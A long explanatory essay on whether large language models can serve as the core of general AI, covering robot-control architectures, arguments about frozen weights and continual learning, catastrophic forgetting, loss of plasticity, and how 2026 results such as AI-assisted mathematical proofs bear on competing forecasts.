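A planner that instructs the other parts of a system in words can't pass on any detail the words leave out. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) points out that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grasp the handle. It is also hard to describe exactly what a neatly folded T-shirt looks like.

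Their remedy is to add pictures to the prompt. A separate world model, based on a pretrained image generator with 14 billion weights, takes the current camera view and the next instruction and generates an image of how the scene should look a little later, for example with the gripper around the handle. π0.7 then tries to match that image. The prompt can also specify the speed and quality of the work. During training, these labels let π0.7 learn from slow or clumsy attempts without copying them when it should do well. A picture still doesn't show how hard to pull, so π0.7 has to learn that from robot data.

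The planner also needs feedback. Hansen and Xu tested whether Gemini Robotics ER 2 could identify from video which fifth of a task a robot had reached. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This was better than the other models they tested, but a planner that misjudges progress this often will sometimes repeat a finished step or leave one too early. Gemini Robotics ER 2 was more accurate, at 91.3%, when finding the moment of an important event, such as when to stop pouring coffee.

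Turning the language model into the policy avoids much of this loss, because the action expert can use the model's internal activity instead of its words. But training the two together can damage what the language model has already learned. The action expert starts with random weights, so its first movements are badly wrong. Ordinary training corrects those errors by adjusting the whole network, including the parts used to recognise a sponge or process Spanish.

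Mixing the original web data into RT-2's robot training reduced this problem. For the model with 5 billion weights, it raised the average score in new situations from 42% to 44%. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced a stronger remedy called knowledge insulation. The action expert uses the vision-language model's activity, but corrections from the action expert's training can't change that model's weights. The larger model instead learns about movement by predicting simplified actions as tokens, much as it predicted words in its earlier training.

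*LabVLA* (2026), a system for laboratory robots, uses the same method so that robot training doesn't weaken its grasp of instructions about rare instruments. Its training reduces a total of roughly

10 × (movement error) + (action-token error) + (errors on other labels),

but the movement error changes only the action expert and its connection to the larger model. According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), this let Physical Intelligence's π0.6 keep its ability to follow instructions while both parts trained at once.

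A gentler option is to train only a small set of added weights. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, found that this prepared a vision-language model for robot control more reliably than retraining the whole model. None of these methods fully solves the problem. Even with knowledge insulation, robots sometimes ignore instructions, probably because the training data lets the policy predict the right action without them. If every recording with a sponge shows a robot wiping, the policy can learn to wipe whenever it sees a sponge.

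Large models are also slow. The biggest version of RT-2 had 55 billion weights and could choose a movement only one to three times a second. An arm moving at half a metre per second would travel 17 to 50 centimetres between decisions, so the model would be too slow to catch a falling cup.

Newer systems therefore plan a short series of movements at once, so the robot can keep moving while the model works out the next series. But the robot may then act on old information. In June 2025, Physical Intelligence presented a way to keep such movements precise despite delays. DeepMind has instead made a smaller action model that runs on the robot, and Parada says it can usually adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples. Hosting models elsewhere is still common. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a cloud service that gives customers access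 to the company's latest models.

### A core with additions, or the wrong core?

These systems suggest either that AGI will be a language model with parts added for memory, movement and checking, or that a language model is the wrong foundation because it needs so many additions.

Goertzel leans towards the second. He calls LLMs "closed-scope" because they cover more subjects than any one person, but only subjects that already appear on the internet. He argues that a model trained on music up to 1900 would never invent progressive jazz. Mindplex's *Could generative AI be on the right path to AGI?* (2025) quotes his later view that such networks could form part of an AGI but "not the whole cognitive part", and reports that he expects the part to be small.

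The essay replies that the model could produce wilder music than usual, most of it unpleasant. People would keep the few interesting pieces, later models would train on them, and new styles might gradually emerge. This is a fair reply, but it is another case of proposing and checking, in which the language model generates varied pieces and listeners select from them, so Goertzel could accept it without changing his mind.

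The essay also suggests that driving is a kind of language, with tokens such as "steer left" and "slow down", so a model like an LLM could learn it. RT-2 tests this idea directly on robot arms. It shows that one network can handle words and movements in the same format, but that learning words doesn't give it new movements.

Goertzel asks which part of a system coordinates the rest and contributes most of the intelligence, and the answer varies between systems. Gemini Robotics ER 2 and Voyager's GPT-4 do most of the coordinating in their systems. In AlphaEvolve, a fairly simple program runs the search, but most of the ideas come from Gemini. In AlphaGeometry, the language model is a minor part, since more than half of the problems the system solved required only the symbolic program.

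The number of parts is weak evidence for either view, since the brain also has specialised parts and people use notebooks and calculators. It matters more whether engineers must add a new part for each new kind of task. Physical Intelligence had to give its robots an action expert, an image generator and, in March 2026, separate long-term and short-term memories. But its π0.7 model uses the same parts for folding shirts, making espresso and loading an air fryer. This is some evidence that a small, fixed set of additions can be enough for many different tasks, at least household ones.

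Another test is whether the whole system improves when developers swap in a better language model, as it should if the model is the core. SayCan, Voyager and AlphaEvolve all did better with stronger models. Results for robot control are less consistent. Ye and colleagues found that newer models usually made better policies, but moving from Qwen3-VL to Qwen3.5 changed most scores by three points or less and slightly lowered the humanoid score. Zhang and colleagues found no reliable benefit from a model's general ability on two of their three sets of tasks. So far, the case for a language model as the core is much stronger for deciding what to do than for controlling a body.

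## Does a pretrained model limit what the whole system can learn?

A pretrained language model could limit what a system can learn, even if it is the best component available for deciding what the system should do. Some critics think such a system can never get far beyond the concepts in the model's training text. Others think a network becomes worse at learning more once it has learned a great deal. If either group is right, developers have a reason to start from random weights even when a pretrained model would save them money at first.

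### Imitating a learner

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes argued that imitating a learner doesn't produce a learner. He gives the example of a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error. It starts with random moves and improves over a million steps because an update rule keeps changing its weights. Suppose a transformer is trained to predict the program's next move at every stage, and developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play on alone. The original program would have kept improving for another 10 million moves, but Byrnes's argument implies that the transformer would not.

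Byrnes thinks a transformer trained to imitate the moves of a program that learns as it plays would not keep improving as the program does, even with every past move in its input. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search through all possible programs, find the one that produced the moves, and run it, including the rule that updates its weights. Training a real transformer can only find the fixed network that imitates the moves most closely. To keep improving, that network would have to reproduce in its temporary activations what the program achieved by changing its weights millions of times. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out where a long learning process leads is to run it.

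Byrnes makes the same argument about imitating people. An LLM can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying an existing branch of mathematics, because people with that knowledge have written plenty of text. But it can't imitate Joe's learning well enough to develop a field nobody has written about. Human geniuses sealed in a virtual world for 100 years would come out with new sciences, but he expects that LLMs with frozen weights would not, however long their inputs were.

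Research on "algorithm distillation", which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, seems to contradict Byrnes. A transformer trains on records of RL agents getting better at their tasks, and then improves at related tasks without changing its weights. Byrnes replies that in the papers he has read, the transformer never does better than the best play in its training records. He compares it to someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a monster and then beats it in two, having learned how to beat the monster but not how to learn. He suggests cutting off the records before the RL agents reach their peak, to see whether the transformer improves beyond that point.

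In the online discussion of Byrnes's argument, one commenter thought a graph in a later paper showed this, but eventually agreed that it didn't. Another trained a small recurrent network to imitate 50 steps of a simple method for choosing between slot machines, and the network kept learning until step 100. So a network can copy a simple learning rule, but Byrnes already accepts that LLMs can imitate a few steps of learning. His claim is about processes that run for millions of steps.

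### The linear algebra test

Byrnes illustrates the limit with a thought experiment. Linear algebra is the mathematics of matrices, the grids of numbers that AlphaEvolve found a faster way to multiply. Suppose developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a model's training text. They train the model, freeze its weights and put several linear algebra textbooks in its input. Could the model then answer hard questions that the books don't answer, and develop the subject further?

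Byrnes strongly predicts that it couldn't, though nobody has run the experiment. He reasons that the concepts in linear algebra depend on one another. For example, an eigenvector is an arrow that keeps its direction when a matrix acts on it, and a reader who doesn't know how a matrix acts on an arrow can't understand that definition.

The design of a transformer makes this harder. A transformer processes each token in a fixed number of layers, and information never passes from a higher layer to a lower one. Suppose a model has 100 layers and needs the first 30 to work out from the textbook what a matrix is. It might need another 30 for matrix multiplication and another 30 for eigenvectors, which leaves 10 for the problem itself. An earlier page that defines a matrix doesn't help much, because layer 5 can't use what layer 30 computed from that page. A model that learned about matrices in pretraining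 can recognise them in its first few layers, which leaves most of the 100 for the problem.

One reply is that models can write out their reasoning. Each token a model writes goes back in at the first layer, so 1,000 tokens allow up to 100,000 sequential steps. One participant in the discussion argued that the model could write its own explanation of a matrix, in terms its early layers can process quickly, and build the next concept on that. RL could reward explanations that help later. It could also train the model to detect when it can't interpret a passage and look for a better one.

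Byrnes answers that the notes only add more text to the books, which already explain matrices well. Each time the model produces a token, it has to interpret both with the same weights as before, and he doesn't think any text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within a single pass through its layers. A human student succeeds because her brain changes over the weeks. If she sent her notes back in time to herself before the course, her earlier self would still need those weeks to learn the material.

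This is more convincing about fluency than about whether the model could do anything at all. Written steps can break a task into parts that require very little understanding. For example, given the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the arrow (1, 1), a model that knows only arithmetic can follow the textbook's rule and write 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, then 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. The result, (3, 3), is three times the original arrow, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector. Byrnes grants that an LLM could follow rules like this without understanding them, but doesn't expect this to produce research. The participant who defended written notes conceded that current models are bad at this kind of learning and that it might be very inefficient. But they doubted that a system would need to invent anything as deep as linear algebra to automate AI research, since models already know the statistics and programming involved.

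The limit on serial steps comes from the network's architecture and frozen weights, not from human text. A transformer agent that had learned everything from its own experience would have the same limit if its developers froze its weights. A network that fed its highest layers' results back to its lowest ones would avoid the limit, even if it had trained on the same books as an LLM.

### Models trained on old text

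The closest real tests use models whose training text stops at a certain date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English. That text should contain no mention of digital computers, let alone the programming language Python. The researchers gave models of this kind a few example programs and up to 100 attempts at each problem in a standard coding test.

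The models solved a few problems, but every correct program was either a single line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the researchers supplied a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the function that decodes it, which only required changing the right plus sign to a minus sign. Models with the same design trained on the modern web, which contains a lot of code, did far better. The old-text models improved slowly as they got bigger.

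Byrnes would expect these results, but the test was also hard for other reasons. The models were small by 2026 standards and were given a handful of programs instead of a textbook. Their training text was also poor, because software had transcribed it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on the same texts typed out by people. Some simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

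Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much more ambitious version, in which a developer would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. In February 2026, The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quoted him as saying, "If that is possible, that would be AGI." Success would be very strong evidence that pretraining on human text doesn't confine a system to the concepts in that text. Failure would be much weaker evidence that it does, since almost every physicist of 1911 would also have failed.

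There may also be too little old text to give a system a fair chance. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. A developer who wanted a model as capable as the leading ones of 2026, but with only the knowledge available to a physicist in 1911, would need another source of practice, such as experiments or automatically checked mathematics.

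People have tried the test on a small scale anyway. Zhang Jiaxin's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026) describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it descriptions of observations that had puzzled physicists of the time, such as the way light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 explanation. Most of its answers only imitated the style of old physics books.

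Even a good answer could be misleading, because later text tends to get into the training data through wrong dates or modern introductions to old books. An early version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, and the current version has learned about the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by testing models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A model that can recall events from after its cutoff was probably trained on later text.

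### New facts and new concepts

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that the failures have a more basic cause than a shortage of text. He accepts that an LLM could derive the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but thinks it could not come up with those assumptions itself. Einstein had too few observations to find them by generalising from data, and he couldn't deduce them because they were the starting point for his deductions. He had to guess an explanation, which philosophers call abduction. Zahavy thinks AI will need world models grounded in the senses to do the same.

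The history of relativity shows that counting regularities isn't enough, but it doesn't show that a system trained on text can't guess at new assumptions. It could propose thousands of sets of assumptions, derive what follows from each, and discard those that conflict with known facts, much as AlphaEvolve does with programs. This might be a very slow way to find relativity, since almost all sets of assumptions are useless, but Zahavy's argument doesn't rule it out.

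An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues shows that good predictions don't guarantee good concepts. They trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to Zhang Jiaxin, the model produced a different law for each system, all of them wrong. The model learned from orbits, not text, so human writing can't have caused the errors. The result should worry anyone who expects prediction alone to produce the right concepts, including designers who want a system to learn physics from video.

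Mullainathan was more impressed when AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026. He called it a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions, although it also combined ideas already in the literature. Two months earlier, Byrnes had cited a consensus among mathematicians that LLMs had not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks. If Mullainathan is right, a system built on a language model can form at least modest new concepts. Later in the year, AI models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and to a solution of the Navier–Stokes fluid equations that breaks down in finite time. These results show how much mathematics can be done without a new framework.

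New facts are easier for a language model than new concepts. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, start from an old statistical result. If 20 out of 100 statements in a sample appear exactly once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next statement will be new. A language model whose probabilities match its data will therefore also put about 20% of its probability on statements it has never seen. Some of these are true and others are false. If a plausible new statement has an average chance *γ* of being true, then

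discoveries / errors = *γ* / (1 − *γ*).

With *γ* = 0.2, the model makes one discovery for every four errors. This ratio may be fine if a laboratory can test all five quickly, but not if each test takes a year.

To check the theory, the researchers trained models on datasets with different shares of facts that appeared only once. They then asked the models for chemical formulas with certain properties, or changes to DNA with certain effects, and counted exact matches with results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models trained on a larger share of facts that appeared once made more discoveries. So pretraining data affects how much a model can discover, but doesn't limit the model to facts in that data. However, the new formulas were combinations of known elements, so the test didn't require models to invent a concept as basic as an element.

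Whole research projects are harder. *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents on steps from 30 scientific papers and reports that they did worse on papers published after their training cutoff. It takes this as evidence that LLMs mostly retrieve and combine what they learned in training. The study came out in June, before the autumn's mathematical results, and its sample was so small that the newer papers may happen to have been harder.

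### Forgetting

Byrnes's frozen model can't learn a new field because its weights don't change. But if the weights are updated by training only on new material, the network tends to lose what it learned before, often suddenly. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, for more than 35 years.

Training a network on a new example can make it get an old one wrong, even if it has only two weights. A simple network might multiply each of its two inputs by a weight and add the results. Both weights are 1, so it has learned to give 2 for the inputs 1 and 1. It is then trained on a new example, in which the inputs 1 and 0 should give 3. Because the second input is 0, only the first weight affects the answer, and training raises that weight to 3. The network now gets the new example right but gives 4 for the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both examples. Training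 would find them if it kept returning to the old example, but training on the new example alone never changes the second weight.

Developers can therefore reduce forgetting by mixing old data with new, provided they still have the old data and can afford to go over it again. Another common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A layer might contain a grid *W* of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 17 million. LoRA replaces it with

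*W* + *BA*,

where *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Only the 65,536 numbers in *B* and *A* change, which is 0.4% of the original number. If the result is bad, the developer can remove the addition and get the old model back. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, and points out that it would take an unwieldy number of them to turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

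In the brain, by contrast, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that barely overlap, while the cortex changes slowly. Google has tried something similar with Nested Learning, a design in which some weights change quickly and others slowly. Its test model, HOPE, beat standard transformers on several tests, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". The tests also didn't show whether HOPE could learn new skills in realistic settings.

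### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also get worse at learning new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones, which is called loss of plasticity. The main evidence comes from a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues. They trained a network on a long series of small tasks, keeping its weights from one task to the next. In each task, the network had to tell apart two kinds of picture from a well-known collection, such as one breed of dog and one kind of boat. The researchers tested it on each task right after training on it, so forgetting couldn't affect the score.

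The network got 89% of the pictures right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as many as a model with no hidden layers would get. The later tasks were no harder, but the network had become less adaptable because many of its units had stopped responding to any input and some of its weights had grown large.

The paper's remedy is continual backprop, which trains the network as usual but keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes. Every so often, it picks one of the least useful units and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't affect the network's answers until training changes those weights. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that ordinary training starts with variety from the random initial weights and gradually uses it up, whereas this method keeps adding more. With continual backprop, the network's performance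 did not decline over the series of tasks.

Another experiment in the paper resembles the choice between a pretrained model and a fresh one. A network learned to recognise five kinds of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage, the researchers compared it with a new network trained from random weights on all the kinds so far. The experienced network was more accurate at first. After 40 kinds, its accuracy began to fall relative to the new network's, and by 100 it was about five percentage points lower. A network trained with continual backprop did not show this decline.

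An LLM's history is very different, because pretraining shuffles its material together instead of presenting thousands of tasks one after another. But other researchers have found some harm after just one earlier round of training. Ash and Adams (2020) trained networks on half of a set of pictures and then on all of it. These networks did worse on new pictures than networks trained on the whole set from the start, though both kinds learned the training pictures almost perfectly. Much of the gap disappeared when the researchers shrank all the weights and added a little random noise before the second round, so they didn't have to discard the trained network.

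The kind of early training affects what a network can learn later. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) first trained networks on blurred pictures. If this went on for too long, later training on sharp pictures never fully repaired the damage. Starting with upside-down pictures did no lasting damage. A network doesn't learn to detect fine detail from blurred pictures, but it can from upside-down ones, which contain as much detail as upright ones. By analogy, text might be a worse start for learning to move a robot arm than for learning law, although the robots that began with vision-language models still did better than those that began with random weights.

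Two studies have found the effect in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez and colleagues trained models on Python code, starting either from random weights or from models pretrained on English text. Pretraining helped a great deal when there was little code, but when there was plenty, small models sometimes did better starting from random weights, an effect the researchers called ossification. Springer and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a model with a billion weights, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After both were trained in the same way to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version did over 2% worse on several tests.

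A pretrained model can be a worse starting point than random weights, but mostly when new data is so plentiful that a fresh network could learn everything it needs from that data. Sutton has roughly this situation in mind when he describes an agent with a lifetime of experience. Most developers today have much less data, such as a few thousand robot demonstrations or some hard problems with checkable answers. Hernandez and colleagues also saw the harm in small models, which have less room for new skills, so the harm may be smaller in the largest models.

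### Can developers fix the models they have?

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" by combining continual backprop with a separate learning speed for each weight. But Javed would use these methods only when training a new model from scratch, because an already trained LLM has knowledge but lacks the learning speeds it should have acquired along with that knowledge.

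Javed uses "from scratch" to mean starting from random weights, so the new model could still train on internet data. His claim counts against starting from the language models of 2026, but not against starting from a language model trained with his methods.

He gave no experiment in support, and earlier work suggests that at least part of the cure can come later. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) estimated how much each weight in an already trained network mattered for its old task. They then trained it on a new task by reducing

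new error + (*λ*/2) Σ *Fᵢ* (*wᵢ* − *wᵢ*\*)²,

where *wᵢ*\* is the weight's old value, *Fᵢ* its estimated importance, and *λ* sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. An important weight pays a high price for moving, while an unimportant one can move almost freely. This let networks learn several Atari games in turn and forget much less than they otherwise would. It protects old knowledge but doesn't make the network any better at learning, so Javed could say that it supplies only half of what he wants. Developers could also reset little-used units in a finished LLM, or spend some time learning its step sizes before putting it to work. Whether that would do as well as starting again is an open question, and an expensive one to settle at full scale.

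### Learning after release

Some products already update a model's weights after release. Javed named two models from the coding tool Cursor: Composer and Tab, which suggests the next edit. He says the company collects data from a very large number of users and makes one update from all of it. In September 2025, Cursor reported that a new version of Tab trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, but users accepted them 28% more often. Large batches help prevent forgetting because no single example can change the weights much.

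Javed complains that users can't teach such a model anything of their own. Someone who wants it to learn an unusual way of organising code is competing with 100,000 other people who want something else. Updating the model on one person's data, one example at a time, would cause the same forgetting again.

Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI presented in February 2026, is one way to personalise a language model quickly. Sakana trained a second network to read a document and immediately produce a LoRA addition for the model, approximating the result of many steps of ordinary training. The information is then stored in the weights and takes up no room in the input. When a commenter raised this as a counterexample, Byrnes replied that it wasn't continual learning in his sense. He means a process that can keep building new concepts on earlier ones, as AlphaZero did over millions of games, and storing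 a document's contents is much less than that.

Others doubt that most jobs require new weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes that models write short notes for themselves and longer documents that they can look up. Suppose a model can take in a million tokens and keeps half of that free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can take over the notes and shorten them. RL could improve the notes by rewarding a model when a fresh copy does well with them, though nobody had tested this particular scheme when the post appeared.

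This would work well for learning a company's preferences and where its files are. It wouldn't pass Byrnes's linear algebra test, and even according to the post, the system only gets more intelligent when the next model arrives. That may still be enough for many purposes. If a model's notes or published work enter the next model's training data, experience does change the weights, but months later.

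In 2026 researchers compared several of these approaches, all of which started from a pretrained model. They turned standard language-model tests into sequences in which new subjects arrived and old facts went out of date. Methods that only rewrote the model's instructions adapted quickly to each stage but did worse on later tasks. Training a model to imitate improved versions of its own answers built up knowledge steadily but was poor at replacing outdated facts. RL was best at replacing them but did worse when the rewards were unreliable. Compressing the input saved computation but didn't make the model much better at learning new tasks.

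### Is the problem pretraining or freezing?

An extension of Byrnes's thought experiment could separate the two. Researchers would pretrain a model on text with no linear algebra in it. They would freeze one copy and put linear algebra textbooks in its input. They would keep updating the weights of a second copy as it worked through the same books and their exercises. A third model would train on the same text and books, but with methods like Javed's from the start. A network with random weights, given only the textbooks, would not be a useful comparison because it couldn't read them.

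If the frozen copy failed and the second succeeded, Byrnes would be right about frozen models, and the remedy would be to let them keep learning. If only the third succeeded, Javed would be right that today's models are a bad place to start, though the third model would still have started from human text. The case for not using human text would be strongest if all three failed and an agent that had learned from its own experience succeeded.

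Ordinary RL is the closest method to the second copy so far. It gave the letter-puzzle network new shortcuts, but these only combined a few rules that the network had already learned. Linear algebra would require many layers of new concepts, and no published experiment has yet tested whether a pretrained model can learn that many layers when it starts with none of them.

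## What does each view predict, and how have the predictions fared?

Both sides have predicted what AI systems will do, and events up to December 2026 provide evidence about some of these predictions. The table simplifies the views, and few people hold every opinion in a column.

| | LLMs will suffice with further training | LLMs will be one part | Something else will replace LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
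| Training compute | Keeps growing, in large data centres | Large for the language model; varies for the other parts | Byrnes: about one gaming graphics card; Silver's simulations may need far more |
| Examples needed for a new skill | Fewer with each generation of models | Few, once another part does the learning | As few as a person needs, but LLMs will always need many more |
| Invention of new concepts | Comes from more RL and longer reasoning | Needs another part, such as a world model or a search program | Beyond LLMs, but not beyond their replacement |
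| Long projects without supervision | Get steadily longer, until an AI can run a company | Need added memory and planning | LLMs will always need people to keep them on track |
| Ceiling set by human data | RL removes it | The other parts remove it | LLMs stay near it; a learner from scratch never has it |

The view that LLMs will be one part of an AGI is the hardest of the three to test. When a system built on an LLM succeeds, supporters of this view can credit the proof checker or search program around the model, and when it fails, they can say that a part was missing.

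### What people forecast

Steven Byrnes made one of the clearest predictions against LLMs in June 2025. He wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* that LLMs will never be able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue, all without human help, no matter how developers train them or what software they add. People manage such projects by themselves. If people were like the AI of 2025, Byrnes wrote, some other intelligence would have to step in repeatedly to give them tasks and keep the company on course.

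Byrnes expects the system that can do this to start from random weights. He guesses that it would need one gaming graphics card, which has less than a thousandth of the computing power that developers used to train LLMs in 2022, and that training might take a couple of weeks. He thought AGI was "probably 5–25 years" away, but had little confidence in the numbers.

The prediction about companies has no deadline, so events can refute it but never confirm it. No AI had run such a company by December 2026. Byrnes expected this, but so did many people who think LLMs will run one later.

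In June 2026, Byrnes added a note to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* taking back the word "plateau". He gave the example of a test with half chess puzzles and half sports trivia. A chess engine could improve every year and still never score more than 50%. The correction makes his view more precise but also harder to refute, because progress on any one kind of task no longer counts against it, although an LLM building a billion-dollar company alone still would.

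Richard Sutton said in July 2026 that AGI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years, according to 胡. Demis Hassabis is undecided between the views. Transformer reports that he sees a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing, and thinks existing techniques might otherwise scale up to AGI with some innovation. Yann LeCun said that nobody will reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs", which would still be true if a larger system with an LLM as one part got there.

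Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that needing a new idea doesn't have to mean a long wait. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *a* years will probably last about *a* years more. In one common form, the chance that the wait ends within the next *t* years is

*t* / (*a* + *t*).

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so he puts the chance of an equally important discovery within three years at 3/(9+3), or 25%. If AGI needs a discovery as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. He also expects companies to put a new design to use quickly, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and the companies now have the data centres.

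The rule extrapolates from a single gap between discoveries, so the numbers are very rough. The next big discovery also may not be the one AGI needs. But Alexander is right that "LLMs are not enough" doesn't imply "AGI is far away". Byrnes and Sutton both reject LLMs, and the early ends of their forecasts fall around 2030.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to answer people who say that if a much better kind of AI were possible, someone would have found it already. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how often prime numbers occur, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics and had long carried a $1 million prize. He wasn't sure that companies would have proved it even if they had spent billions of dollars trying.

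On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more Lean than people had ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

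The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came much sooner than forecasters expected. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 2035 just before the announcement and the 2040s as recently as July. Some of those forecasts were probably out of date. In August, Anthropic described an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but found a related new result.

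Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, then finding the right version of the real problem to apply them to. From there, Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge. For example, the argument links many copies of one construction into a chain, and Claude suggested a chain of length √*X* for a sum over numbers up to *X* (1,000 links for numbers up to a million). The work took about six weeks, starting from a related result that OpenAI had published on 6 October.

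The proof is strong evidence against a low ceiling set by human data. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that imitation quickly brings LLMs up to existing human knowledge, and that it is unclear how to make them much better after that, but developers have found a way at least in mathematics. The proof also fits badly with his expectation that LLMs will remain research aids comparable to Google or a code library, since neither of those outpaces the mathematician using it.

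The proof doesn't refute Byrnes's main argument, though, which was that an answer can exist for a long time before anyone finds it. The proof is an example of this, and the brain's learning algorithm could be another. Byrnes never predicted that AI would fail to prove the hypothesis.

The proof also doesn't show that an LLM can manage a long project alone, because Alpöge chose the problem and supplied the starting ideas. It is less clear what the proof implies about an LLM's ability to form new concepts. Alpöge says the argument descends from one that the mathematician Stepanov used on a related problem, but that it also needed new ideas and far more mathematics than expected.

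Mathematics also has the features that let AlphaZero learn without human games. Lean can check each practice proof exactly and with little compute, which provides a clear reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, wrote after the announcement that the methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". If he is right, the proof is good evidence that the methods will work for programming, but little evidence that they will work for running a company.

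### Hundreds of other problems

OpenAI's October release gives a better idea of how often AI succeeds than a single famous proof does. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) reports that the manuscripts presented solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. So the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them, which is a remarkable rate for research problems.

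These results counter an old complaint about LLMs. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel recalls asking Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, two years earlier why models that know so much about many fields don't connect ideas from them to make discoveries. Models now do this in mathematics on a large scale, and one solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which also carried a $1 million prize, in 88 hours.

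The results support the view that LLMs can make discoveries with little supervision once someone has given them a problem, but they don't show that LLMs can choose the problem. Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proof is deeper than calculation, and that deciding which questions to ask and inventing new fields are deeper still. He sees very little evidence that AI can do either. Patel accepts this, but replies that AI solved a prize problem without those abilities, so lacking them may matter less than people assumed.

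Patel and Byrnes can both be right. Patel's reply is a good one if the goal is to settle a conjecture, but a long list of settled conjectures doesn't show that LLMs can invent something like group theory. Byrnes's prediction that they can't develop whole new fields is therefore still untested.

Some of the year's other results are harder to judge. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists work that AI helped to produce over ten days in November, including solutions to combinatorial problems by a 16-year-old running AI on her laptop and a possible framework for a quantum theory of gravity. A computer can check the solutions and the mathematics of the gravity framework, but only experiments can show whether the framework describes nature. The article adds that people still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and must interpret the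 results.

### Software and AI research

Software offers a more direct test of long projects. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how a single engineer supervised Claude while it translated about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. People who expected LLMs to handle longer and longer projects were right about this kind of work. But a translation has an unusually clear goal because the old program shows what the new one should do, while someone founding a company has no such example to copy.

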